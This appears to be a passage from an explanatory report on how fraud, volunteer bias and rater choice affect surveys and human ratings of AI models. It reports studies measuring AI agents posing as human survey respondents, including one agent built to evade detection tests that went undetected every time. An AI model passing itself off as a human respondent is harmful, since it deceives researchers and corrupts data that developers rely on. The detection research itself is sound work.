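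YouGov gives two causes. It had not applied some of its anti-fraud checks properly, and the survey had quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity. Genuine volunteers are scarce in some of those groups, and fraudsters claim to belong to them because they expect more surveys and rewards. Quotas meant to make the sample more representative therefore also made it more vulnerable to fraud. YouGov recruits from its own panel rather than a marketplace, but this did not prevent the problem.

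The Bible Society "repeatedly sought and received assurances" about the method, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. It couldn't check for itself because it had no access to the fraud-detection systems. YouGov can't run all its newer checks on the old data, so the size of the error remains unknown. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* describes plans to repeat the survey at the same size and add probability surveys by other firms, with results due in the autumn.

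Sometimes the company selling the data commits the fraud. US prosecutors have charged eight people with conspiring to bill $10 million for fabricated market-research data. Langer quotes the government's account that senior leaders at Op4G, later Slice, recruited people they called "ants" between 2014 and 2024 and paid them a small fee to pose as genuine respondents. By May 2026 at least three defendants had pleaded guilty, and the court had postponed the first sentencing from 12 May to 11 August. Because the ants were human, a test for software might not have caught them.

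### How many answers come from AI

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that a language model can pass as a human survey respondent. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* that showing what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can do is not evidence that people are using them on survey platforms. Several groups have since tried to measure how common these agents are.

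Westwood and Frederick (2026) looked for unusual typing speeds and pasted text on Prolific. They put the rate at 4.4 percent, according to Langer, and called it a lower bound.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Some tests proved useless because more than 16 percent of these people failed them. They kept five tests, each failed by fewer than 2 percent of these people but more than 40 percent of commercial AI agents. They counted anyone who failed at least one of these five as possible AI.

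| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4 percent |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0 percent |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6 percent |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8 percent |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8 percent |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3 percent |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6 percent |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0 percent |

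The samples are small, and Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person. If 2.4 percent of genuine online respondents also fail, and the tests catch every agent, then about 3.7 percent of the Prolific sample and about 40 percent of the Mechanical Turk sample was AI. These figures may be too high, because people at home look things up and paste text in ways that people under observation don't. They would be too low if better agents went undetected, which Zhang and colleagues think is unlikely for now. An agent built with full knowledge of their tests escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are not much reassured by this, because the cost of running agents has fallen so fast.

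Gordon and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that they flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Their detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans. The responses it flagged in the field probably came from older scripted bots, because they showed low comprehension, while the chatbots the team tested outperformed people on nearly every measure. Prolific built the detector, funded the study and employs two of its authors, including Gordon. The study used participants with high approval ratings, which may have lowered the rate. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, and points out that outside researchers can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

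Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the evidence for widespread contamination is weaker than claimed. They accuse Westwood of conflating three things: people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain panel accounts with no human involved. A platform that tracks accounts over time has more chances to catch the third kind. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. They say that Westwood and Frederick published neither their questionnaire nor their analysis, and apparently took no standard steps to limit chatbot use before reporting a rate. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's papers, rejected the reply. One coauthor of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

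The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it applies equally to the Prolific detector and doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues, who released their data and materials. The distinction between humans who get help and agents that work independently probably explains part of the gap between 6 percent and less than 1 percent on the better platforms, since tests of typing and pasting can catch both. Every study that covered Mechanical Turk found it far worse than the other platforms. No comparable measurement exists for probability surveys, as Enns and Marshall point out, although a fraudster can't simply sign up for one.

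Human fraud still seems to be the larger problem. Leib Litman and colleagues showed pictures to Mechanical Turk workers with a record of bad data, and 96 percent named the objects in Indian English, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The team also invited respondents suspected of being bots to video interviews, and people appeared. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against bad data, but Westwood agrees in Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that the most common kind of fraud is probably people rushing for the reward.

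### Crowdworkers who ask a chatbot

A genuine, eligible crowdworker may still hand the work to a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 percent of crowdworkers had used one for a summarising task, and about 30 percent in a later study. Workers in both studies had no instructions about chatbots. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy tasks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is closer to an upper limit on language model use than an estimate of it, because people also copy text to translate it or paste in their own drafts.

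These figures mostly concern writing, and much less is known about rating. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better submits only a click. The most effective single test in Zhang and colleagues' study relied on typing behaviour, so it can't be used here. If 300 of 1,000 raters consult the same chatbot, the developer has 700 human judgements and counts the chatbot's opinion up to 300 times. This may also increase agreement among the raters, which many developers would take as a sign of quality.

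### What screening removes

Researchers try to filter out bad respondents, but the filters also remove good ones. The simplest filter is an attention check, such as an instruction to choose "Silver" from a list. In the 2020 Pew study, 84 percent of bogus respondents passed that check. At that rate, it would catch about 10 of the 60 bogus respondents in a hypothetical sample of 1,000. If 5 percent of genuine respondents also failed through inattention (an invented figure), the check would remove 47 of them, and the bogus share would fall only from 6.0 to 5.3 percent.

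Even with better tests, many of the people flagged can be genuine when a platform has few careless or fraudulent respondents. If genuine respondents fail as often online as they do in person, about four in ten of the people whom Zhang and colleagues flagged on Prolific were genuine, compared with fewer than one in 25 on Mechanical Turk.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three stronger filters on 11,114 opt-in respondents surveyed just after the 2024 US election. The first used questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station (10 percent said yes), and flagged 18 percent of the sample. The second, a commercial prescreening service, flagged 48 percent. The third kept only people who gave a name and address that matched a national voter database, and removed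 64 percent.

Before screening, 7 percent of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. Trap questions cut this to 1 percent and prescreening to 2 percent, but matching raised it to 12 percent. About half the sample had declined to give a name and address, and these people were mostly honest respondents who wanted privacy. Of those who declined, 3 percent said yes to at least 10 questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed to give their details.

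All three filters made the estimate of the election result worse. The unscreened sample had Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 percent, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Screening put Harris ahead by 3 to 7 points. Mercer suggests that bogus respondents tend to claim they voted for the winner, and that these claims had offset a surplus of Harris voters among the genuine volunteers. Removing false answers therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate, because selection bias remains and the false answers may have been offsetting it.

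Filters also change the make-up of the sample. Prescreening flagged people with a high-school education or less 13 percentage points more often than college graduates. Some had presumably lied about their education, but others may have been real people who read slowly or found the questions confusing. If so, weighting by education restores the group's share of the sample by giving extra weight to its more attentive members.

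Approval-rate filters raise the same difficulty. They admit only crowdworkers whose past clients accepted at least 95 percent of their work. Kennedy and colleagues accept these filters for experiments but call them "a dubious criterion" for polls meant to cover people of all abilities and education levels. Developers who want to know how ordinary users judge a chatbot's answers have similar reason to be cautious, since many users skim. If past clients rejected work because it differed from the majority's answer, the filter also favours people who tend to agree with the majority.

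Researchers can show how much screening changes an estimate by publishing the estimate before and after, with the number of people removed and the reasons. Stricter identity checks would keep out more fraud, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry are the most likely to refuse such checks. Online recruitment was especially useful for reaching these people.

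## Comparisons and experiments in volunteer samples

Selection bias and false answers distort levels, such as the share of people who find a chatbot's outputs harmful. Often a developer needs only a contrast, the difference between two levels, such as whether people flag model A's outputs less often than model B's. A volunteer sample can get both levels wrong and still get the contrast right, because subtracting one level from the other cancels any error they share.

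Suppose younger raters flag 20 percent of A's outputs and 25 percent of B's, while older raters flag 40 and 45 percent. Younger people make up half the population but 80 percent of the volunteers. The volunteers will flag 24 percent of A's outputs and 29 percent of B's, while the population would flag 30 and 35 percent. Both volunteer rates are 6 points too low, but the difference between A and B is still 5 points.

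### What random assignment protects

In a survey experiment, the researcher splits the participants at random and shows each half a different version of a question. Because the split is random, the average answer in each half estimates what the average would have been if all the volunteers had seen that version. The difference between the two averages estimates the average effect of changing the version among these volunteers. Their reasons for joining the panel don't bias this estimate, because random assignment makes the two halves similar on average.

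The random split also assigns volunteers to each half with known probabilities, which opt-in recruitment lacks, so researchers can justify a margin of error for the difference between the halves. With n people in each half and shares p₁ and p₂, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), or 6.2 points for two halves of 500 and shares near 50 percent. This margin covers chance differences between the halves, but not error from who volunteered.

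In a preference comparison, each rater sees both responses, so the developer randomises the positions of the responses rather than which rater sees which response. If raters pick the left-hand response 55 percent of the time when two responses are equally good, a model that always appears on the left will seem to lead an equally good model by 10 points. With random positions, each model appears on the left about half the time, so its share averages 50 percent.

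Whether the contrast holds for the target population depends on how the effect varies between people. Meng's formula covers this case too, with σ as the standard deviation of the effect across the population and ρ as the correlation between the effect and taking part. If the effect is the same for everyone, σ is zero and so is the error, however unusual the volunteers are. The error is also zero if the effect varies for reasons unrelated to participation, because then ρ is zero.

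### When the lead depends on who rates

Suppose model A leads by 10 points among younger raters and trails by 10 among older ones. In a pool that is 80 percent younger, A is ahead by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. In a population split evenly by age, the models are tied. Randomizing the order of the responses doesn't correct this, because the same unbalanced pool rates both. A larger pool with the same age mix doesn't correct it either. Weighting by age would restore the tie if the older raters judge as other older people do.

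With two groups, the error is one group's excess share of the pool multiplied by the difference between the groups' leads. Here that is 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. If A led by 10 points among younger raters and 8 among older ones, the same pool would be off by only 0.6 points. An unrepresentative pool is also less likely to reverse the order of two models than to distort the size of the lead, because a model that leads in every group leads in any mixture of those groups.

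Whether an effect is constant across groups also depends on the scale. If every group flags A's outputs half as often as B's, the ratio of the two rates is the same among the volunteers as in the population. But if younger people flag 20 percent of B's outputs and older people flag 40 percent, the difference between the rates is 12 percentage points among the volunteers and 15 in the population.

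### Survey experiments repeated with crowdworkers

Researchers have tested this by running the same experiment on Mechanical Turk and in other samples. In *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012) repeated an experiment that asks some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor", which policy experts regard as the same thing. They compared the responses of 329 crowdworkers with those from the General Social Survey, a nationally representative face-to-face survey of Americans.

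| Sample | Too little spent on "welfare" | Too little spent on "assistance to the poor" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 17 percent | 55 percent | 38 points |
| General Social Survey, 2010 | 24 percent | 68 percent | 44 points |

The crowdworkers' levels were 7 and 13 points lower than the survey's for the two wordings. The difference between wordings was 38 points among the crowdworkers, 6 points smaller than in the survey. With about 165 crowdworkers per wording, the margin of error on that difference is about 9.5 points, so chance alone could explain the smaller effect.

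Another of their experiments repeated one by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people choose between a disease programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among the students in the original study, 72 percent chose the certain programme when the wording counted lives saved and 22 percent when it counted lives lost. Among 450 crowdworkers, the figures were 74 and 38 percent. The wording shifted choices in the same direction in both groups, but by 36 percentage points among crowdworkers and 50 among students. Because students are also a convenience sample, this comparison doesn't show which figure is closer to the effect in the general population.

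The third replication is a better test because Kam and Simas ran the original study, a variant of the disease problem, on a probability sample. In a statistical model of who chooses the gamble, the coefficient for the wording was 1.07 in their study and 1.18 among crowdworkers. Each has a standard error of 0.10, so the estimates are compatible.

Three experiments with large effects are a small test, but Mullinix, Leeper, Druckman and Freese (2015) repeated 20 and found a correlation of 0.75 between the effects on Mechanical Turk and those in national probability samples. Krupnikov and Levine (2014) found weaker agreement for experiments that they expected to affect some groups more than others, with a correlation of 0.41 between Mechanical Turk and YouGov. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, since YouGov's panel is also opt-in and random noise in small experiments lowers any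 correlation. Still, the formula predicts weaker agreement when effects differ between groups.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, asked why average effects agree so well across samples. They compared 27 experiments on nationally representative samples, mostly drawn from a probability-based panel, with their replications on Mechanical Turk, using 101,745 responses in all. They made the comparison within 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race.

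The effect in a group differed significantly between the two samples in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15 percent. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so some of the differences are probably real. They seem to be differences in the size of the effect, because the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

Coppock and colleagues then compared groups within each experiment. The groups that responded most strongly in the original were mostly not the ones that responded most strongly on Mechanical Turk, because nearly all the groups responded about equally and the differences between them were mostly noise. They conclude that the samples agree mainly because effects vary little between people, which means that σ in the formula is small.

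The samples agreed because these particular effects were nearly uniform, not because volunteering is unrelated to how people respond. Researchers therefore can't expect similar agreement on a new subject without asking whether its effects are uniform too. The groups were also small and the categories coarse (race was only white or nonwhite), and Coppock and colleagues are confident that larger samples would reveal differences in how effects vary, though not large ones.

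### Careless answers, missing groups and correlations

Careless respondents inflate estimates of rare traits in surveys, but in experiments they usually shrink the measured effect, because people who ignore the wording answer both versions alike. If 10 percent of participants do this, an effect of 44 points becomes about 40, and if 40 percent do, it becomes about 26. Roughly 40 percent of Mechanical Turk respondents may have been AI in the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues. An AI agent that reads the wording could move the result in either direction. The replications all date from 2018 or earlier, before AI respondents were a serious concern, so they are weak evidence about a platform with many automated respondents.

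Another concern is that participants who have seen the disease problem several times may recognise it and give the answer they think is consistent. Berinsky and colleagues judged habitual participation to be a modest problem, but Mechanical Turk was only a few years old at the time.

They also advised caution when older or more conservative people might respond differently, because the platform had few of either. If 5 percent of the 1,000 participants in a hypothetical experiment were over 60, only 25 of them would see each version, and the margin of error on the effect in that group would be about 28 percentage points. The researcher could easily miss a large difference between older and younger participants and conclude that the effect is the same for both.

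Random assignment protects comparisons between the conditions a researcher assigns, but not correlations between traits people bring with them, such as age and interest in technology. Suppose a population has equal numbers of younger technology enthusiasts, younger non-enthusiasts, older enthusiasts and older non-enthusiasts, so age and enthusiasm are unrelated. Two percent of each group join a panel, except for the older non-enthusiasts, of whom 0.5 percent join. Half of the panel's younger members will then be enthusiasts, compared with 80 percent of its older members, so enthusiasm will appear to rise with age.

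The replication of Kam and Simas's study gives a hint of this. In the original, more educated people were somewhat less likely to choose the gamble and richer people somewhat more likely, with coefficients of −0.21 and 0.21. Among crowdworkers the signs were reversed, at 0.03 and −0.02. None of the four coefficients is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they don't establish a real difference between the samples. But the close match on the effect of the wording isn't evidence that these correlations match too.

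### Whether different raters rank AI models differently

A preference comparison uses random order, as an experiment does. The share of people who prefer model A's answer is a contrast between two models, but it is also a level of opinion, like the share who prefer one candidate. Tastes in answers may well vary more than reactions to a change of wording. The 27 experiments also left out conjoint experiments, where people typically choose between two described options. These are probably the closest survey equivalent to a preference comparison. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that rank the same models with different raters.

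The largest is HUMAINE, a project of Prolific. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), all Prolific employees, had 23,404 Prolific participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns before picking a winner or declaring a tie. The researchers estimated each model's overall strength, with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to census data.

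Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best model under the study's statistical assumptions. The order of the models below it depended on who was rating. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 54. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

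Some of these changes in rank exaggerate the differences in preference between groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a tiny change in preference can shift one of them by several places. However, the statistical model pulls each group's estimates towards the overall ones, which tends to understate real disagreement. Participants also chose their own topics, so if older people asked about different things, part of the age difference may come from the questions and not from how people of different ages judge the same answer.

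Prolific overstates the effect of weighting to census data when it claims that this makes the leaderboard reflect "the population rather than the sample". The adjustments covered age, ethnicity and politics but not education or gender, and weighting can't change who took part within each group. Prolific also sells access to participants by demographic group, so it benefits from a finding that such groups disagree. But it has released the data, which lets outsiders check the analysis.

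Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, reanalysed those data along with votes from LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They grouped the LMArena votes by prompt language. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups preferred different models 42 to 47 percent of the time. Language groups must disagree less often about the typical pair.

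They also calculated which mixture of models would have the highest win rate in the language group where it did worst. If one model had beaten every rival in every group, the best mixture would have been that model alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro won on the pooled votes, but the best mixture also contained three other models, so the overall winner must have lost to some rival in some group. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) likewise reports that separate rankings for each language family match the votes better than a single global ranking, although a ranking fitted to one group's votes has an advantage in matching them. Neither result isolates differences between raters, because a vote on a Polish prompt depends on both how well the model writes Polish and what Polish speakers like.

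In *Whose Gold?* (2026), a crowd and a pool of experts ranked six models in the same order, but the models' win rates changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 points between the two groups. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. This implies that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5 percent chance of swapping places, and that two models 1 point apart have about a 35 percent chance.

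The six models kept their order partly by luck. When the researchers resampled the items and recalculated both rankings, at least one model changed place in 28 percent of the resamples. Such changes are more likely on public leaderboards, which list many more models with smaller gaps between them.

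## Whom raters are meant to represent, and whether it changes their ratings

A pool of raters can only be biased relative to some target population. In an election poll, the target is the people who vote. For ratings of a chatbot's answers, it might be the chatbot's users, everyone whom the answers could affect, a profession such as medicine, or the company's own policy staff. A pool that badly misrepresents one of these groups may represent another well, so the developer has to choose the target before anyone can judge whether the pool is representative.

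### Four meanings of "representative"

People use "representative" in at least four senses. Suppose a developer wants 100 raters for a chatbot whose users are 70 percent under 40, 25 percent between 40 and 64, and 5 percent 65 or older.

A pool with the same proportions as the population has 70, 25 and 5 raters from the three age groups. A pool that covers the population's variety has about 33 from each, so that the developer can see how older users react. A pool of typical cases might consist of 100 office workers in their thirties. A developer can also draw 100 names at random from the list of users. This pool would usually include between 1 and 9 people over 64, so it resembles the population only roughly.

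Of the four, only the random draw justifies an ordinary margin of error, since a miniature of the population assembled from volunteers matches it only on the characteristics used to choose them. Typical cases are enough to check whether the instructions make sense, but they don't show how much opinions vary.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes two of these senses. A pool is diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its make-up roughly matches the population's. These aims can conflict when the number of raters is limited. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of a population and a developer can afford 100 raters, drawn at random within each group. With 90 majority and 10 minority raters, the margin of error on a 50 percent share within the minority is 31 points. With 50 of each, it is 14 points. But to describe the whole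 population, the developer must weight each majority rater by 1.8 and each minority rater by 0.2. By Kish's formula, this reduces the effective sample size (counting only random variation) from 100 to 61, and the overall margin of error grows from 9.8 to 12.5 points.

The DICES dataset, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, is diverse but not representative. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, aimed to recruit 120 American raters, with equal numbers in 12 groups formed by crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. After removing people for poor work, they had 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. A fifth of the pool was Asian, compared with well under a tenth of American adults, and almost half belonged to Generation Z. This mix suits the dataset's purpose of comparing groups, but the unweighted share of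 raters who call a conversation unsafe is a poor estimate of the share of Americans who would.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) uses two senses of "representative". Its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers come from 75 countries, which provides variety. It also includes samples from Britain and the United States that it calls "census-representative". According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, these are samples of 300 people matched to quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They therefore mirror the national populations on only those three characteristics.

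### Extension, evidence and authority

The kind of rater pool a developer needs depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, describes three roles raters can play in training a model on human preferences.

In the first role, extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The designers should recruit people who are likely to judge as they would, and may overrule any label they dislike. Disagreement between raters is noise around the designers' view. A population margin of error is irrelevant because the raters represent only the design team. It would make more sense to report how often raters match the designers. If they match on 85 percent of 200 randomly chosen items, that figure has a margin of error of 5 points, which comes from sampling the items.

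In the second role, raters supply evidence about something the designers don't know. This may be a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, in which case the designers should recruit people in a position to know it, and disagreement means that somebody is wrong or the question is unclear. Or it may be a fact about what a community thinks. Then the simplest approach is to recruit a sample of the community, as a pollster would, and the disagreement is part of what the designers want to measure. (Coyne allows for another option, recruiting people who are unusually good at judging what the community thinks.)

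In the third role, raters have authority. Who they are gives the developer a reason to act on their verdict, even if the developer thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature" and requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the public and that the developer agree to be bound by them. Disagreement is then legitimate, and the usual way to settle it is a vote.

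It is less clear whether a margin of error matters for this third role. A vote in parliament has none, because it is a decision and not an estimate. But these raters are entitled to decide only because they mirror the public. If 52 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen raters vote for a rule, the margin is 3.1 points, so another random sample could easily have produced the opposite decision. That seems a good reason to require more than a bare majority or to use a larger pool.

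| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | Is a population margin of error relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Noise | No |
| Evidence about a fact | People in a position to know | Error, or an unclear question | No |
| Evidence about a community's views | A sample of that community | Part of the result | Yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group of the public | Legitimate difference, settled by a vote | Only to show whether another draw might have decided otherwise |

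### A dose, an insult and an election

Coyne classes ratings of a chatbot's claim about the correct dose of a medicine as evidence about a fact. If five pharmacists each have an 80 percent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If five members of the public each have only a 40 percent chance, because most people share a misconception, their majority is right 32 percent of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further. A perfect random sample of 1,000 adults would estimate the share of people who believe the claim, with a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, but that wouldn't help determine whether the dose is safe.

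The second item is a response that repeats an insulting word. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so the developer needs something like a poll. Suppose the word refers to a group that makes up 8 percent of the population, and 80 percent of its members and 25 percent of everybody else find it offensive. Only 29 percent of people overall would find it offensive, so a majority vote would label it inoffensive. Coyne therefore recommends recording the share instead of a yes or no. The developer also has to decide whose standard counts. If the question is whether the word hurts the people it refers to, the relevant population is that 8 percent, and a random sample of 1,000 adults would include only about 80 of them.

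Coyne's political example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He assigns this to authority. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but argues that refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. It might be clearer to separate the question of who won, which is a fact that no vote of raters could change, from the policy question of whether a company's product should answer, on which the public may have a claim to be heard. Even then, someone has to choose whether the raters should represent the American public or the chatbot's users worldwide.

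DICES shows how much the choice of role can matter. Google's trust and safety experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, labelled all 350 conversations in the American part of the dataset, as did the diverse pool. The majority of the pool disagreed with the experts on 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4 percent the reverse. The crowd was wrong on a third of the items if its job is to extend the experts' judgement, but the same labels may all be correct if its job is to report what a varied public thinks.

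Some of this gap probably comes from the majority rule, which counts a conversation as safe even if 45 percent of raters considered it unsafe. A cautious company might want to act on such a conversation. Lowering the threshold would bring the crowd's verdicts closer to the experts', even with the same individual ratings.

### Objections to the three roles

One objection is that people whom a company hires, instructs and can dismiss have no authority over it. Coyne replies that institutions often create bodies that bind them, as governments do with independent agencies, and that a developer could set the rules in advance and then not interfere. This is possible, but Coyne concedes that such consent is seldom explicit. A volunteer pool also fails his other condition because its members were not randomly selected, and whether quotas make it representative enough is disputable. Very few existing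 pools therefore qualify for this role.

The scheme is also hard to apply to preference comparisons, because a rater who picks the better of two responses makes a single choice that may reflect accuracy, tone and politics together. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements of each quality, with different raters where the roles differ. This costs more, and the developer then has to decide how much each quality counts in the final score. Coyne acknowledges that this problem is unresolved, but points out that every method of training on preferences involves such weights. He suggests that the choice of weights could itself fall under one of the three roles, but somebody would still have to choose that role.

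People disagree about which role raters should fill. In Coyne's scheme, the choice depends mainly on whether the standard behind a question is an objective fact, a convention of some community, or neither. Someone who thinks harmfulness is objective will look for experts, while someone who thinks it depends on local norms will commission a poll. The scheme clarifies what they disagree about but doesn't settle the disagreement.

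Distinguishing between raters as evidence, as an authority, and as an extension of the designers also helps catch contradictions. A company might remove raters who disagree with its staff and then present the ratings as the public's preferences. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering" because it makes the company look less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is. Raters can't be both an extension of the designers and an authority, because selecting them for agreement with the designers removes the independence on which their authority would rest. They can be both evidence and an authority, like a jury, which people respect both for tending to be right and for being chosen at random.

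### Whether background moves ratings

The choice of rater pool matters only if people judge differently, and most research on whether they do concerns offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American Mechanical Turk workers to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words. The workers also answered questions about their politics, beliefs and background.

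Ratings of the prejudiced posts varied most with raters' beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (correlation −0.51), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.37). Demographic differences were smaller. Women rated the posts 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did. Black participants gave an average rating of 3.85 out of 5 and White participants 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

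The correlation with racist beliefs is partly circular. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some of the posts expressed those attitudes, so people who held them would be expected to take less offense. The effects also depended on the kind of post. Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. For posts with swearing, the strongest association was with traditional values, at 0.25, and this time conservatives were more offended.

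In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, which is closer to how developers build datasets. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give prejudiced posts lower ratings, but the associations with politics, gender and race were no longer significant for these posts. The study may have been too weak to detect them, because it had fewer raters and measured each belief with a single question. Neither study can show that background causes the differences, because the participants were volunteers and researchers can't assign backgrounds at random.

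Most other work also suggests that ratings depend on who the raters are. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues (2022), in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters who belonged to neither group. Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that demographic variables influence judgements of offensiveness, and Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that social and political attitudes affect labels for sexism and misogyny. In the preference study by Petrova and colleagues, age affected model rankings more than ethnicity or politics did.

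DICES adds evidence on agreement within groups. Each of its 104 remaining raters judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't be due to their judging different items. White raters were the most likely to give the same answer as one another, and multiracial raters were the least likely. On a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, however, Latino raters agreed most. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others in how people see safety. Each racial group had only 13 to 25 raters, so a few unusual people could change such results.

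Quality control can also change the demographic makeup of the rater pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of 123 raters, mainly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Those removed included 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. These numbers are too small to show that the filter affects groups differently, but they are a reason to report who was removed.

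### How a weak predictor can shift an average

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a trait accounts for. For the prejudiced posts, racist beliefs account for 26 percent and politics for 14 percent. Gender accounts for about 2.5 percent and race for about 1 percent, when the differences between groups are converted into correlations. The remaining variation is between people of the same gender or race.

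A person's race is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate the posts. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would find the posts more offensive than a randomly chosen White one about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if race made no difference. These figures are based on each person's average over five posts. Single ratings vary more than these averages, so background would explain even less of the variation in them.

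Group averages can still differ noticeably, because averaging cancels out individual variation but not differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the racial difference that Sap and colleagues measured. Group membership then explains only about 2 percent of the variation. But suppose raters flag a response when their reaction passes some threshold. If half of the first group flags it, 62 percent of the second group will. If the first group makes up 80 percent of the pool but 50 percent of the population, the pool's flagging rate will be off by 30 percent of that 12-point gap, or about 3.5 points. That is slightly more than the margin of error for 1,000 raters.

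Raters' beliefs affect their ratings more than their demographics do, and demographic quotas don't necessarily balance beliefs. A pool can match the census on age, gender and ethnicity and still consist mostly of people with similar politics. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, 59 percent of participants were liberal and 29 percent conservative. Balancing such a pool by race would do little to correct its political imbalance. Similarly, demographic weights did little to correct measures of political engagement in the opt-in surveys that Mercer and colleagues tested.

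Differences between raters can also carry over into automated systems. Sap and colleagues compared their second set of ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those from people who scored low. They call this a pilot analysis, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

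### How wording and layout change labels

Raters may also disagree for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five sources of problems with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. The list is based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Each source has a different remedy. Replacing the raters won't fix an ambiguous instruction, for example, and sincere differences of opinion will remain even after the instruction is rewritten. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement in DICES from careless work or poor task design.

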